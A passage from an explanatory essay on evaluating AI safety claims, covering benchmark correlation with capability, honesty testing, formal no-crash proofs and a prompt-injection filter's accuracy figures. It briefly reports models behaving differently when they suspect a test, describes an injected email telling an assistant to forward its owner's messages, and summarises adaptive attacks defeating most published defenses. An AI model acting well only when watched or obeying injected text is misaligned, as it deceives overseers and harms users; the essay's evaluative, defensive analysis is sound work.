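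Test scores can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and co-authors, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, examined whether popular safety benchmarks measured safety separately from general ability. The study combined each model's results on ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one ability score, and checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score across dozens of models. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could therefore raise its "safety" score just by building a more capable model.

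On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, however, more capable models generally got worse safety scores, as one would expect if they knew more. A startup that reports a better safety score should therefore compare its product with an unprotected model of similar ability.

The study covered the models and tests of 2024, and researchers have since tried to build better tests. In 2025 Ren and others released MASK, which measures honesty separately from knowledge by comparing the beliefs a model states under neutral conditions with what it says when pressured to say something else. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. A wider review that year by Andrew Bean and co-authors examined 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16% of the underlying papers used statistical tests to compare models, so some of the reported differences may have been due to chance.

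Testing is also harder now because models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that Apollo studied this with OpenAI before the current pilot. A good score may therefore show only that a model behaves well when it suspects it is being tested.

### A claim with clear limits

Software verification offers an example of a safety claim with a stated scope. Developers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs but can't show that none are left. Even a 16-byte input has more than 10^38 possible values, and trying a billion of them every second would take about 10^22 years.

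In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had replaced some of these tests with proofs. A formal proof covers every input in a stated range by reasoning from the program's rules, and a separate program can check each step. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the work covered the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). That is too many for a person to read, but people don't have to trust Claude's judgment if the checking program works.

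EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply only to 239 places where a test program calls the libraries, about two per library. They cover inputs smaller than 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux. Within those limits, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code).

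The proofs do not show that a library works correctly, so an image library might turn every photo upside down without ever crashing. The proofs also do not cover the parts of a library that the 239 test programs never reach, or the compiled code that most servers and laptops run, since those machines don't have RISC-V processors. It would therefore have been false to advertise that "Claude has proved that 123 libraries are secure."

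This approach works because programmers can define a crash exactly. Nobody has defined bad medical advice or a deceptive answer that exactly, so for now most claims about how AI models behave will have to rely on tests and statistics.

### Five questions for a safety claim

The earlier tests for token sales were whether a venture had a working system, whether it had paying users, and whether insiders were free to sell. Many safety startups would pass these tests, so their customers need to ask about the claims the startups make.

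| Question | Workado's "98% accurate" | The proofs of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which failure does it cover? | Wrong labels, without separating falsely accused writers from missed AI text | Crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions |
| Measured against what? | Mainly academic writing, according to the FTC | All inputs under 64 megabytes, at 239 entry points |
| Tested by whom? | Independent testers, who found 53% on general writing | A program that checks each step of the proof |
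| Under what pressure from an adversary? | Not stated | Any input within the limits, including one an attacker designs |
| Who is paid if the answer is yes? | Workado | Anthropic and Theorem, which both gain business from a success |

A seller will nearly always profit from a yes, so the last question can't disqualify a claim on its own, but it shows how much the answer to the third question matters. A tamper-evident log like Botchain's could not show whether the test was good.

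Lakera's filter mainly targets prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. For example, an email might tell an AI assistant to forward its owner's messages to a stranger. When Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera, it said the technology detected more than 98% of attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of harmless inputs.

The two figures are more informative than Workado's one, but their meaning depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 1,000 attacks. The filter would catch 980 of them and miss 20. A customer that blocked every flagged request would also block up to 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones. At that upper limit, only about one flagged request in six would be an attack.

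The announcement did not describe the test behind these figures. Lakera does publish scores on its own benchmark, PINT, which contains more than 4,000 inputs. In May 2025 it listed its filter at about 95%, ahead of several competitors. That score combines attacks and harmless text, so it doesn't contradict the 98%. Lakera sensibly keeps the inputs private so that nobody can train a product to pass the test, but it also created the test on which it has the best score.

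Pressure from attackers matters most here because they can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once. A real attacker may do better by learning from each failure, or worse if the customer blocks the account after a few alarms.

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested this kind of persistence in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. In the original tests of most of these defenses, almost no attacks had succeeded. Lakera's filter was not among the 12, but several filters of the same general type were. It is reasonable to assume that the 98% figure describes ordinary attacks and that a determined expert would get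 through much more often.

The filter could still be worth buying, because most attackers are not determined experts, and a customer can limit the damage by giving its AI assistant fewer permissions. Check Point and Lakera both stood to gain if customers believed the figures, so a careful customer could run the filter on its own traffic for a month and pay outside testers a bonus for each attack that got through. The bonus would give the testers a financial reason to prove the figures wrong.
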